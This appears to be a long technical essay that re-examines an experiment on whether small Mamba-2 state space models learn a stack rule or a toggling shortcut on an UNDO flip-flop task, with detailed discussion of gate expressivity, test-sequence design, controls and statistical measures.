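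The proof looks at a string made up entirely of 1s. The first layer receives the same token at every step, so its gate α and its increment β never change, and each entry of the hidden state follows

h_t = α h_{t−1} + β.

If α is less than one, h approaches the fixed value β/(1 − α). If α is one or more, h either stays constant or keeps growing in one direction. The layer then rescales its numbers to a standard overall size, so growing values converge too. The next layer's input therefore also converges, and the same argument applies to that layer. At finite precision, an output that converges eventually stops changing, so it cannot keep matching the correct answer, which alternates forever.

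A gate of −1 would avoid the problem, since with β = 0 it reverses the sign of h at every step. A gate of 1 and an increment of 1 would keep an exact count of the 1s, but the model would then have to determine whether an arbitrarily large number is odd. Sarrof and colleagues argue that this is extremely hard for a network's usual layers, particularly after rescaling.

The same limit applies to the toggle rule. After "write 0" and N UNDOs, it gives 1 exactly when N is odd. (The task forbids this sequence because there is only one write to cancel, but the toggle rule has no such restriction.) A model that could apply the toggle rule to runs of UNDOs of any length could therefore compute parity.

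The theorem applies to Mamba-2. Dao and Gu define its gates as numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the gate as α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t), where Δ_t is always positive and A_t is always negative, so the gate can come close to zero but never go below it.

To explain the results, Zhou speculates that the shared gate favours simple operations on a single number, such as changing its sign. This is in tension with the fact that a non-negative gate cannot change the sign of the number it multiplies. State space models with non-negative gates can express the general form of the correct rule with a depth limit, but not the general form of the toggle rule.

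But the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out ten toggles. A single cell can count the UNDOs since the last write if each write resets it to zero and each UNDO adds one. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a layer can read such a counter exactly up to any fixed limit. With a limit of ten, the rest of the network only has to learn which of the eleven possible counts are odd. Any cap on the stack's depth also caps the number of UNDOs that can follow a write, so the network can express the toggle rule on legal sequences of limited depth.

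Training can also find methods that work only over a limited range of lengths. On parity, a two-layer Mamba gave the right answer at every position in 80 per cent of strings of up to 50 symbols, and a three-layer one in 91 per cent. On strings of 51 to 100 symbols, these figures fell to 4 and 17 per cent. Zhou's models reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary UNDO sequences, but that doesn't establish which method they used either.

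The single-flip rule is a more natural candidate for such models than unlimited toggling because it doesn't require tracking parity, and two flip-flop memories can implement it for sequences of any length. The two rules agree whenever exactly one UNDO follows the last write, so evidence from isolated UNDOs supports both equally.

### Negative gates and rotations

Newer architectures remove the limit on parity, sometimes with a very small change. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) replaced each Mamba gate s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Mamba's gates are the eigenvalues in the title, the factors by which an update scales the hidden state in particular directions. The change requires no extra computation. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them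 on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's parity score in the best of three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000.

They also showed that even models whose updates mix the entries of the hidden state cannot compute parity at every length if all the eigenvalues are real and non-negative. If the gates are real and act on each entry separately, a model cannot count modulo 3 even when the gates can be negative, because at finite precision its state eventually alternates between at most two values when the same token keeps arriving.

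Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues introduced in March 2026, solves this with rotations. It groups the entries of the hidden state into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For each token, it moves each point closer to the centre and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token. Half a turn reverses the point's sign, and a third of a turn lets the model count modulo 3. On a parity scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100, compared with 0.90 for Mamba-2. Mamba-3 scored 2.27 without the rotations and 1.56 with rotations whose angles didn't depend on the input.

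Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, found the same pattern. To test the explanation more closely, they built two variants in which the numbers in each pair still influenced each other but no longer rotated. Both scored below 4 on parity, so linking the numbers without rotating them was not enough. On counting modulo 3, Mamba-3 scored 95.26 and Mamba-2 scored 0.04.

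Rotations don't provide a stack. Although they are reversible, the model can undo a write only if it knows which rotation to reverse. The UNDO token doesn't show whether it cancels a 0 or a 1, so the model would still need to have stored that bit. Rotations in the same plane also give the same result in any order, but a stack depends on the order of writes. For tasks in which order matters, *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds reflections to the rotations and reports better tracking than standard Mamba-3 on rearrangements of five objects and on a shell game. Slots that a model can overwrite separately preserve the order of writes without rotations or reflections.

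Negative gates and rotations give a model a simple way to toggle. A write can set a number to +1 or −1, and each UNDO can then reverse its sign, with no need to count. If the training data contain mostly isolated UNDOs, a model of this kind could toggle more than Mamba-2 does, even though it is more expressive. Training the same network on the UNDO task once with gates between 0 and 1 and once with gates between −1 and 1 would test Zhou's interpretation directly. If the errors come from toggling, the wider range should make answers alternate more consistently between runs of UNDOs of odd and even length. If the answers depend on the last written bit but do not alternate in either version, the recency or single-flip rule would be a better explanation.

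## Building the test sequences, controls and measures

A test needs runs of UNDO of both odd and even length, because toggling and recency give opposite answers after an odd run and the same answer after an even one.

### Sequences that separate the rules

*Controversial stimuli* (2019), a paper on computer models of human vision, recommends comparing rival models on inputs they classify differently, because at least one model must be wrong on each. An input that merely fools one model is less useful, since it may fool the other in the same way. Likewise, if toggling and recency give the same wrong answer on a sequence, a network that also gives that answer has departed from the stack rule, but it could be following either shortcut.

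Three writes are enough to separate all four rules. After "write 0, write 1, write 1", a read should give these answers.

| Rule | After one UNDO | After two UNDOs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 1 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 |
| Single-flip | 0 | 0 |
| Recency | 1 | 1 |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers across the tests with one UNDO and two UNDOs. If the test used only one UNDO, the stack and recency rules would both give the correct answer, and if it used only two, the toggling and recency rules would give the same answer. A model that always answers 1 would still match the recency rule on both tests. The inverted writes 1, 0, 0 distinguish them, because each rule's answers invert while this model still answers 1.

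For longer runs of UNDOs, the tester can record how often the model's answer equals the last written bit, separately for each run length. If the bits are independent coin tosses, the stack rule gives 50 per cent for any run of one or more UNDOs. Recency gives 100 per cent and the single-flip rule gives 0 per cent. Toggling alternates between 0 and 100 per cent as the run gets longer, so the tester needs more than one run length to see the pattern.

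Neighbouring bits also need to match as often as they differ. If the writes alternate between 0 and 1, every value on the stack is the opposite of the one above it, so the toggle rule is right at every depth. If all the writes are the same, recency is always right. After several UNDOs, the two bits to compare are the last written bit and the restored bit, which may be far apart on the stack. When these match in exactly half of the sequences at each run length, each of the three shortcuts is right exactly half the time. Using every combination of bits equally often guarantees this, whereas random bits achieve it only on average.

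### Length and token mix

Long runs of UNDO are rare in training, which makes failures on them harder to interpret. Zhou trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens, in which 80 per cent of instructions were ignore, 10 per cent read, and 5 per cent each write and UNDO. The hardest test has eleven writes in a row, then ten UNDOs, then ignores and a final read. These sequences fit within 50 tokens, so Zhou argues that a collapse in accuracy on them is separate from any difficulty with longer sequences.

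Sequences of this length occurred in training, but writes and UNDOs make up more than half of the instructions in this test, compared with a tenth in training. The chance that ten randomly drawn instructions are all UNDOs is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. A model might fail on such a sequence just because the sequence is so unusual, whatever rule the model follows elsewhere.

Rearranging the same instructions would help check this. The tester can write one bit, follow it with ten pairs of "write, UNDO", and finish with the same ignores and read. The sequence has the same length and token mix as Zhou's, and the correct answer is still the first bit, but the stack never holds more than two bits. If a model answers these sequences correctly but fails on Zhou's, the token mix alone cannot explain the failure.

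For short runs, the tester can stay closer to the training data by generating sequences exactly as in training and keeping those on which the rules disagree. This method produces almost no long runs, so the tester has to build sequences for those separately and score them separately. In both cases, changing one bit leaves the length and order of the instructions the same, so the paired sequence is about as similar to the training data as the original.

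### Control changes

A model whose answer changes with a discarded bit might react to any change at all. Similar changes elsewhere in the sequence can rule this out. Consider a version of the task in which ignore instructions carry bits, as in the original flip-flop language, and take the sequence

write 0, write 1, UNDO, write 1, write 0, UNDO, ignore 0, read.

The correct answer is 1, the bit stored by the third write. The table shows whether the answer should change when the tester inverts one bit. The last column shows whether it would change for a model that answers with the last bit it observed, whatever instruction came with it.

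| Inverted bit | Stack rule | Toggle, single-flip and recency rules | Last observed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth write (discarded recently) | same | changes | same |
| Second write (discarded earlier) | same | same | same |
| Third write (live, on top) | changes | same | same |
| First write (live, covered) | same | same | same |
| First write, with another UNDO before the read | changes | same | same |
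| Ignored bit | same | same | changes |

Changing the live bit on top tests whether the model uses the value it should restore. The covered bit should have no effect until another UNDO exposes it, so testing it with and without that UNDO checks that the model has kept it and doesn't use it too early. Changing an older discarded bit helps locate a fault. If only the fourth write affects the answer, a rule based on the last written bit is a good explanation. If the second write does too, discarded values are affecting the output more generally.

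When an ignore instruction carries a bit, the most recently observed bit may not be the most recently written one, though the two are easy to confuse. Zhou describes the toggle measure as a test of reliance on the most recently observed bit, but tests it by changing discarded values. In Zhou's example, ignore instructions carry no bit, so the most recently written bit is also the most recently observed. In the language of Liu and colleagues, most instructions are ignores with a random bit attached, so the last bit before a read is usually one the model should ignore. A model that copied that bit would almost never change its answer when a discarded value changed, so it could appear to pass the test even though only half its answers would be right.

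The continuation after the UNDO should also vary. Adding ignores shows whether the discarded bit loses its influence with distance, and adding another UNDO checks the next value down. Adding a new write followed by its own UNDO restores the same answer, but all three shortcuts then depend on the newly cancelled bit instead of the old one. Any remaining effect of the old bit must therefore have a different cause.

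### Two designs that look for changed answers

Other tests of this kind leave out changes that should make no difference, for reasons that seem to count against using discarded values. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models can predict how a software service will respond after an edit to its code or stored data. Each of the 255 scenarios ends with 40 fixed calls to the service. Most responses are the same with or without the edit, so replaying the unedited service's responses matches 75.7 per cent of them, slightly more than the best of the four models did. The main score therefore covers only the 2,476 responses that the edits change, on which replaying scores zero.

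Zhang proposes a similar safeguard, a no-intervention baseline, for a future test of stored values. The tester would work out what each value would have been without the edit and give credit only for correct predictions that differ from that value. Otherwise a model could get credit for copying what it had already seen.

With a discarded value, this rule would leave nothing to score, because the correct answer is the same with and without the change. The error to look for is a change in the answer when there should be none. Zhang tests for that error too, by pairing each scenario with a companion in which the edit affects no response. DeepSeek V4-Flash gave a wrong response in 21.2 per cent of its well-formed predictions on the companions, and Kimi K2.5 in 24.7 per cent. Zhang warns against reading this score alone, since a model can improve it by ignoring edits. In the main test, about a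 third of DeepSeek's errors on responses that should have changed were the old response. For discarded values, the change to a live bit guards against rewarding a model that ignores edits.

Some of the companions' edits would have mattered after a different series of calls, and both models did worse on these than on edits that had no effect in any series tested. DeepSeek scored 75.2 per cent on the first kind and 81.7 per cent on the second. A discarded bit resembles the first kind because it would have mattered without the UNDO. This suggests another control: repeat the same edit with the final UNDO left out. The correct answer then depends on the bit, so the model's answer should change with it. If it doesn't, the model may never have registered the bit, and its insensitivity after the UNDO means little.

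*CTE-Bench* also shows that earlier answers can reveal the correct response. Repeating the latest visible response to the same call was right for 19.3 per cent of the changed responses when the prompt included the correct earlier responses, and for 3.3 per cent when it did not. In the flip-flop format, the model could copy the restored bit from an earlier read after the same UNDO, so the safest choice is to score only the first read after an UNDO.

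Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, changes numbers in school maths problems to test the working that a language model has written out. The method turns the working into a small program, changes one number in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer. It then asks the model the changed question and compares the two answers. Hegde sets five conditions, or guards, for a usable change:

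- at least one candidate's working uses the number;
- the number appears only once in the question;
- its replacement doesn't match another number there;
- the new question still makes sense;
- at least one candidate's predicted answer changes.

Under these conditions, 937 of 1,319 questions allowed a test.

The guards exclude unused numbers because every candidate program would predict the same answer after the change, so good and bad working would look equally consistent. A discarded bit is irrelevant to the correct answer, but the candidate rules here differ in whether they use it. When the bit changes, the stack rule predicts the same answer, while the toggle rule uses the bit and predicts a different one. The discarded bit therefore satisfies Hegde's guards on use and on changed predictions, provided that the shortcuts count as candidates. The guards would exclude a bit that no candidate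 uses, such as an ignored bit before anyone has proposed the last-observed rule, but such a bit can still serve as a control.

Hegde's test rejected 45.5 per cent of the correct solutions, largely because the model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, often got the changed question wrong. A mismatch could mean that the working was bad or only that the model got the second answer wrong. The UNDO task avoids this source of error because the tester knows the correct answer to both sequences.

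Bit sequences can't satisfy the guard against matching numbers, since the opposite of a bit will match many others in the sequence. Using, say, ten possible values would make errors easier to trace. If the model answered 7 and the only 7 in the sequence was the cancelled value, the error would clearly have come from that value. But inverting a value would no longer have an obvious meaning, so the toggle rule would need a new definition.

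### Counting all answers or only correct ones

Counting only correct answers, as Zhou did, can make a shortcut look less common than it is, though it seems a reasonable way to find right answers reached on the wrong basis. Suppose a model toggles on a quarter of balanced sequences with one UNDO and follows the stack rule on the rest, using the same rule for both members of each pair. Its sensitivity rate is 25 per cent. Half of the toggled answers are wrong, so counting only correct answers excludes them and lowers the rate to 12.5 / 87.5, or 14.3 per cent.

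Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, analysed this effect in tests that alter a step in a language model's written reasoning and check whether its answer responds appropriately. Let C be 1 when the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 when the altered run shows the response that the tester is counting. Restricting the count to correct answers then changes the measured rate by exactly

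Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much A and C rise and fall together. In the toggling example, A stands for a changed answer, and the formula gives −0.094 / 0.875, or −10.7 percentage points, which is the difference between 14.3 and 25.

On arithmetic tasks, Pan and Pan found that the restriction raised the rate of appropriate responses for all four models they tested, including by 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3. Part of the reason seems to be that models tend both to solve easier problems and to respond appropriately when a step in them changes. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap. The restriction makes the model look better both in these experiments, where a higher rate is better, and in the toggling example, where a lower rate is better.

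Pan and Pan recommend counting every case if the tester can judge the response to every change, which is always possible in the UNDO task. The rate among correct answers is still worth reporting because it measures how easily a right answer becomes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the model uses a shortcut.

### A symmetry between right and wrong answers

In some designs, a tester who has only the accuracy and the rate among correct answers can work out the other rates. For this to work, the change must be its own inverse, as inverting a bit is, and preserve the test distribution, so that each sequence is exactly as likely as its paired copy.

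The two kinds of one-sided error are then equally frequent, as in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs:

P(right, then wrong) = P(wrong, then right).

Let α be the accuracy, c the sensitivity rate among correct answers and e the rate among errors. With one-bit answers, a changed answer always turns right into wrong or wrong into right. The left side is therefore αc and the right side is (1 − α)e, which gives

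e = αc / (1 − α)

S = αc + (1 − α)e = 2αc.

In the toggling example, α is 0.875 and c is 0.143, so e is 1 and S is 0.25. Every error comes from toggling, and inverting the discarded bit corrects it.

Since e cannot exceed 1, c cannot exceed (1 − α)/α. At 90 per cent accuracy, the rate among correct answers can be at most 11.1 per cent. A much higher figure would mean that at least one condition had failed or that the accuracy came from a different set of sequences. If a task has more than two possible answers, a model can also change from one wrong answer to another, and the identity covers only changes between right and wrong.

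The second condition is easy to break. Suppose the test set contains only sequences of the form "write a, write b, UNDO, read" in which a and b differ. Inverting b makes the two bits equal, so no paired copy belongs to the original set. A model that always toggles would be right on every original and wrong on every copy, and "wrong, then right" would never occur. Changing only discarded 1s, never 0s, causes the same problem. Balancing equal and unequal bits also makes the rates easier to interpret.

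A tester can make the symmetry exact in the sample by using each member of every pair as an original. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, calls a pair with its inputs swapped the "mirror" of the original pair. If the sample includes every mirror, the number of moves must be the same in both directions, and any difference points to a mistake in the code.

The symmetry also rules out McNemar's test, a common statistical test that compares the number of answers that change from right to wrong with the number that change from wrong to right. Hegde used it to compare ways of correcting answers. In one comparison, 58 wrong answers became right and 50 right answers became wrong, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.50). The test was suitable there because the question was whether a method improved overall accuracy. In a balanced test of discarded values,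 the two numbers are equal on average even if every answer changes, so finding no difference does not show whether the network is sensitive to those values.

### Sampling error and random seeds

A sensitivity rate needs an error margin and a precise definition. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends specifying both the distribution of inputs and the rule for choosing interventions, since changing either one changes what the rate measures. For the UNDO task, this means stating the run lengths, the balance of bits, the continuation and which discarded bit the tester inverts.

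The usual formula for the margin, based on the normal distribution, works badly near zero, where a good model's rate should be. If none of 100 pairs shows a change, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent level. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the normal formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide. The choice matters less when the rate is not close to 0 or 100 per cent. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), with 264 successes in 300 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 83.8 to 91.2 per cent and the normal interval from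 84.3 to 91.7.

Rates measured on wrong answers are usually much less certain than rates measured on correct answers, because an accurate model makes few errors. For example, if 40 of 940 correct answers change, the Wilson interval is 3.1 to 5.7 per cent, but if 40 of 60 wrong answers change, the interval is 54 to 77 per cent.

These intervals assume independent pairs. Several changes to the same sequence are not independent, nor are a pair and its mirror, so treating them as separate evidence makes the margin too small. Zhang handles a similar problem by resampling whole scenarios instead of individual predictions. The equivalent here is to resample groups of related sequences.

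The tester also needs to fix the sample size in advance. A conservative formula in Asiaee's paper gives about 740 independent pairs for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 4,600 for 2 points, whatever the true rate. These sample sizes don't hold if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee offers wider intervals, called confidence sequences, that remain valid under repeated checking.

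Measuring how much results depend on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data, requires training several networks, not just adding test sequences. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the rules disagreed, a model following the correct rule would score 100 per cent and one following the simpler rule would score 0. They trained models from 80 seeds in each setting. In one setting with six-layer models, most scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, although all had the same architecture and training data.

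The UNDO task could produce the same split, since the toggle and stack rules agree on many training sequences. An average across runs would then be misleading. If half the runs toggled and half used a stack, the mean sensitivity rate after one UNDO would be 50 per cent, even though no individual run would have a rate near that. Each run therefore needs its own result, and a few runs may not be enough. If each run had a one-in-five chance of learning the stack rule, the probability that none would learn it is 33 per cent with five runs and 11 per cent with ten.

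### Measuring shifts that don't change the answer

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Before choosing an answer, a model gives each possible token a score called a logit. The logit for 1 minus the logit for 0 is the log odds of 1 against 0, and a discarded bit can shift this difference without changing the answer. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the answer stays the same and its probability barely changes, but its log odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6.

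*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that assess cognitive impairment from speech, uses log odds partly because they still change measurably when a model is already confident. It also reports how many correct answers change, but leaves that figure out of its significance tests. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes the two tokens to compare before intervening, so the score has the same meaning throughout. The measure also works on questions the model gets wrong, so there is no need to keep only the questions it gets right.

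In the UNDO task, the direction of the shift also helps distinguish recency from toggling. When the discarded bit changes from 0 to 1, recency pushes the log odds towards 1, while toggling after an odd number of UNDOs pushes them towards 0. If a model uses recency on some sequences and toggling on others, the shifts can cancel in the average, so the average absolute shift is worth reporting alongside the signed average.

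Dividing by the shift from a live bit shows the relative size of the effect. Asiaee describes a similar ratio, limited to values between 0 and 1, for experiments on activations. That limit would be a mistake here because it would turn every negative shift, including those from toggling, into zero.

A cancelled bit could still slightly affect the logits of a correct model that has one memory slot for each depth, so a logit shift that never changes an answer is not an error.

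## The UNDO Flip-Flop experiment and what its numbers show

Zhou trained small Mamba-2 models on the UNDO flip-flop to see whether they would learn the stack rule through ordinary training, and concluded that they learn to toggle instead. The results are good evidence that the networks in the experiment didn't learn the stack rule. The evidence that they toggle is mainly three percentages from a single trained network, and toggling explains those percentages poorly.

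### Models, training and accuracy

The models had one or two layers and a width of 16, so 16 numbers represent each token between layers. Zhou kept them this small to discourage memorisation, and compared one layer with two because the slot design for nested brackets needs two. The models trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens, mostly ignores. In the tests, a sequence counted as correct only if the model answered every read in it correctly.

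For comparison, Zhou trained the same two models on the plain flip-flop language. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Task | Layers | Epochs | Accuracy, up to 50 tokens | Accuracy, 51 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flip-flop | 1 | 25 | 100% | 96.25% |
| Plain flip-flop | 2 | 5 | 100% | 99.05% |
| UNDO flip-flop | 1 | 100 | 95.95% | 79.10% |
| UNDO flip-flop | 2 | 100 | 98.55% | 87.35% |

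The UNDO models never reached 100 per cent accuracy, and they lost far more accuracy on longer sequences. Zhou attributes an "excess" decline of 11 to 17 percentage points to the UNDO instruction, but those figures are the full declines. Subtracting the declines on the plain task leaves an excess of about 10 points with two layers and 13 with one.

The paper argues that insufficient training is unlikely to explain the errors, partly because training was meant to continue until the models had fully converged. But both UNDO models reached the 100-epoch limit without fully converging. The training settings may also have been a poor fit for the task. The width, learning rate and batch size match those Sarrof and colleagues used for a one-layer Mamba on the plain flip-flop, a much easier task. When they trained Mamba on nested brackets, they tried widths from 20 to 100 and learning rates of 0.001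 and 0.01, which are about 3 and 33 times Zhou's.

Errors this small also occur on tasks with no stored value to restore. Sarrof and colleagues tested a language with a single type of bracket nested up to twelve deep, so a model only has to track the depth. On strings of up to 50 symbols, Mamba scored 93.65 per cent with one layer and 99.90 per cent with two, even after a search for good settings. Some of the errors on the UNDO task could therefore come from losing count of the depth.

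### The pressure test

Zhou then ran the two-layer model on the pressure test, in which eleven writes are followed by ten UNDOs and the correct answer is always the first bit. The model was right on 41.10 per cent of these sequences, which is worse than guessing.

To find out why, Zhou measured two rates on 552 sequences that the model had answered correctly. The "Local Toggle Heuristic Rate", which measures how often the answer is sensitive to changes in discarded values, was 38.04 per cent (210 sequences). The "Deep History Loss Rate", which is meant to detect whether the model has lost access to values buried in the stack, was 2.17 per cent (12 sequences).

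Zhou concludes from the first rate that the model often inverts the latest bit instead of retrieving an earlier one. Zhou also concludes from the low second rate that the model still stores the earlier values, so its errors come from failing to retrieve them.

The paper gives two reasons why training might favour toggling. The first is that most UNDOs in the training data are isolated, and Zhou says that toggling and the stack rule give the same output for an isolated UNDO. The second, which is speculative, is that Mamba-2's shared gate favours sign changes, although a non-negative gate cannot make them.

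Zhou acknowledges that the experiment used only one random seed and one configuration, included no transformer for comparison, and did not test the newer Mamba-3. Zhou also concedes that the slot design may not carry over to Mamba-2.

### How well a shortcut could do on ordinary sequences

The calculations from here on are a re-analysis that is not in Zhou's paper. They assume the written bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, as in Liu and colleagues' data generator. Zhou says the experiment follows their settings.

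With such bits, toggling matches the stack rule after an isolated UNDO only if the cancelled and restored bits differ, which happens half the time. Training therefore penalises a model that toggles, but we still need to know how often.

Let u_m be the probability that an UNDO has occurred since the last write, after the opening write and m random instructions. Each further instruction has a 5 per cent chance of being a write, which ends the condition. It has a 5 per cent chance of being an UNDO, which starts the condition as long as there has been a second write to cancel. This gives

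u_{m+1} = u_m − 0.05 u_m + 0.05 (1 − u_m − 0.95^m),

where 0.95^m is the probability that no second write has occurred. The formula treats an illegal UNDO as having no effect. Its solution is

u_m = ½ − 0.95^m + ½ × 0.9^m,

or about 20 per cent after 20 instructions and 40 per cent after 45.

To convert this into accuracy, we need the number of tokens per instruction. Zhou says the shortest pressure-test sequence has 33 tokens, which fits two tokens for each write (the instruction and its bit) and one for each UNDO or read, since 11 × 2 + 10 + 1 = 33. Ignores carry no bit in the paper's example, so they presumably take one token. If sequence lengths are evenly spread, about 20 per cent of the ordinary sequences and 46 per cent of the longer ones have an UNDO between the last write and the final read. A shortcut gets half of these wrong, so its accuracy is at most about 90 per cent on the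 ordinary sequences and 77 per cent on the longer ones.

Both of Zhou's models did better than that, as the table shows. The second row is a rough estimate for a different imperfect rule, a memory that holds only the top two bits of the stack. It handles a single UNDO correctly, but after "write a, write b, write c, UNDO, UNDO" it has to guess, because it dropped a when c arrived.

| | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens |
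|---|---|---|
| Toggle, recency or single-flip rule | at most 90% | at most 77% |
| Memory of the top two bits | 98.5 to 99% | 88 to 90% |
| One-layer model | 95.95% | 79.10% |
| Two-layer model | 98.55% | 87.35% |

The two-layer model scores close to the two-bit memory on both kinds of sequence. Two matching figures are weak evidence for a particular mechanism, and the match depends on how many tokens an ignore takes. If ignores also took two tokens, the limits for the shortcuts would rise to about 95 and 82 per cent, and the two-bit memory would make almost no errors on ordinary sequences. The two-layer model would still beat the shortcuts.

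These limits contradict Zhou's statement that toggling is "statistically sufficient" for the training data. The two-layer model failed on only 1.45 per cent of ordinary sequences. Even if toggling caused all those failures, the model could have toggled on at most about 15 per cent of the final reads that followed an UNDO. On the rest, it must have used some method that usually restores the right bit.

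A model with a shallow memory would also do worse on longer sequences, because longer sequences tend to build deeper stacks. Zhou argues that good results on the plain flip-flop task rule out a general difficulty with length. But the plain task never requires the memory to hold more than one bit, however long the sequence, so those results provide little evidence about how a model handles deeper stacks.

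The pressure test uses a much deeper stack, of eleven bits. The model had probably seen almost no stacks this deep in training. Even among sequences with 48 random instructions after the opening write, only about one in 9,000 would contain ten more writes, and in most of those, UNDOs would keep the stack from reaching eleven bits.

### Why toggling doesn't explain the 41 per cent

After ten UNDOs, toggling and recency both give the last written bit. That bit is independent of the first bit, so a model following either rule would be right half the time.

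The same is true of every rule that ignores the first bit, including the single-flip rule, the two-bit memory and a model that reads the wrong slot. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of sequences answered with 1 when the first bit is 1 and 0 respectively, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₀).

A rule that ignores the first bit has p₁ = p₀ and scores 50 per cent. An accuracy of 41.10 per cent requires p₁ − p₀ = −0.178, so changing the first bit from 0 to 1 makes the model less likely to answer 1, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The first bit therefore affects the answers, but tends to shift them in the wrong direction.

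Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 1,300 or more independent sequences the result would be at least six standard errors below 50 per cent. Unbalanced bits could be responsible, but a toggling model would score 41 per cent only if the first and last writes differed in 59 per cent of the sequences. Having more 1s than 0s would make them match more often than not. A fixed tendency for neighbouring writes to repeat or alternate would also leave them matching at least half the time, because they are ten steps apart, an even number. The generator would need a more direct bias towards different first and last bits, and the paper mentions none.

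The sensitivity rate points in the same direction. Suppose that Zhou measured it by inverting the last written bit. A model that always toggled, or always used recency, would then have a rate of 100 per cent, compared with the reported 38 per cent. Because inverting a bit preserves a balanced test, the symmetry between right and wrong answers also gives the rate among the errors:

0.411 × 0.3804 / 0.589 = 0.27.

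Inverting that bit would correct every error caused by toggling, but only about 27 per cent of the model's errors. The table below shows what this means for 1,000 sequences.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes with the last written bit | 156 | 156 | 50% |
| Answer does not change | 255 | 433 | 37% |

Because of that symmetry, the model is exactly 50 per cent accurate on the sequences where the last written bit matters. All the shortfall below 50 per cent comes from the other sequences, where that bit makes no difference and toggling cannot be the cause.

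A model could come close to both results without any toggling by answering with whichever bit was less common among the eleven writes. The first bit is more likely than not to belong to the majority, so this rule is right only 37.7 per cent of the time. Inverting the last written bit changes 32.6 per cent of its right answers. If each write carries about 5 per cent less weight than the one after it, the figures become roughly 40 and 39 per cent, compared with Zhou's 41.10 and 38.04.

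A network might behave like this if it kept a running tally of recent writes and learned to subtract from it at each UNDO. One subtraction could restore the right answer in typical training sequences, but ten in a row could overshoot and reverse the tally's sign. This mechanism is speculative, and many other rules could fit two numbers equally well.

### A mismatch in the sample sizes

This analysis treats the 552 correct sequences as the 41.10 per cent that the model got right on the pressure test, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. The accuracy figures in the main results are all multiples of 0.05 per cent, which suggests test sets of 2,000 sequences. In a pressure test of that size, 41.10 per cent would be 822 correct sequences. For 552 to be 41.10 per cent, the test set would need 1,343 sequences, which is an unusual size.

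Zhou may therefore have measured the two rates on a separate sample. If the model was right on 552 of 1,000 sequences in that sample, for example, the sensitivity rate among its errors would be 47 per cent instead of 27. By the same symmetry, 38.04 per cent of right answers can change only if the model's accuracy on the sample is 72 per cent or lower. The model scored 98.55 per cent on the ordinary sequences, so the 552 sequences can't be a balanced sample of them.

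The main results contain a similar oddity. For all four models, the reported training accuracy matches, to two decimal places, the accuracy on test sequences of up to 50 tokens. That would be a surprising coincidence for the two UNDO models if the figures came from different sequences. If both came from the training data, the short-sequence figures would not show how well the models handle new sequences.

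### Two rates without formulas

Zhou explains the purpose of the two rates but gives no formula for either. Each pressure-test sequence has ten discarded bits, and the paper doesn't specify which of them the test changes or how, though both affect what the 38 per cent figure means.

| Change to the discarded values | Rate if the model always toggles | What a rate of 38% would suggest |
|---|---|---|
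| Invert the last written bit | 100% | The model uses this bit in a minority of its right answers |
| Replace the last written bit with a random bit | 50% | The model uses this bit in about 76% of its right answers |
| Invert one of the ten at random | 10% | Several discarded bits matter, which toggling doesn't predict |
| Invert all ten together | 100% | Discarded bits matter in a minority of right answers, but any of them could be responsible |

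The second option is the most favourable to Zhou's interpretation. A random replacement equals the original bit half the time, so even a model that always toggled would change its answer in only half the cases. But the problem with the 41 per cent would remain, because the model would still score 50 per cent on the sequences where the last bit mattered, so it would have to score only 26 per cent on the others.

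None of these options separates toggling from recency, since both rules copy the last written bit after ten UNDOs.

The "Deep History Loss Rate" is harder to interpret. Zhou says it concerns values beneath the top of the stack, but after ten UNDOs the stack contains only the first bit, so there is nothing beneath it. At least three definitions would loosely fit the description.

The rate could be the share of right answers that stay the same when the first bit changes, although they should change. A model that always toggled would have a rate of 100 per cent, because its answer doesn't depend on the first bit. A rate of 2.17 per cent would mean that nearly all the right answers depend on that bit. By the symmetry argument, the model's answer would then follow the first bit in about 40 per cent of all sequences, take the opposite value in 58 per cent and not depend on it in 2 per cent. This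 would be good evidence that the model stores the first bit, and equally good evidence that it isn't simply toggling the last one.

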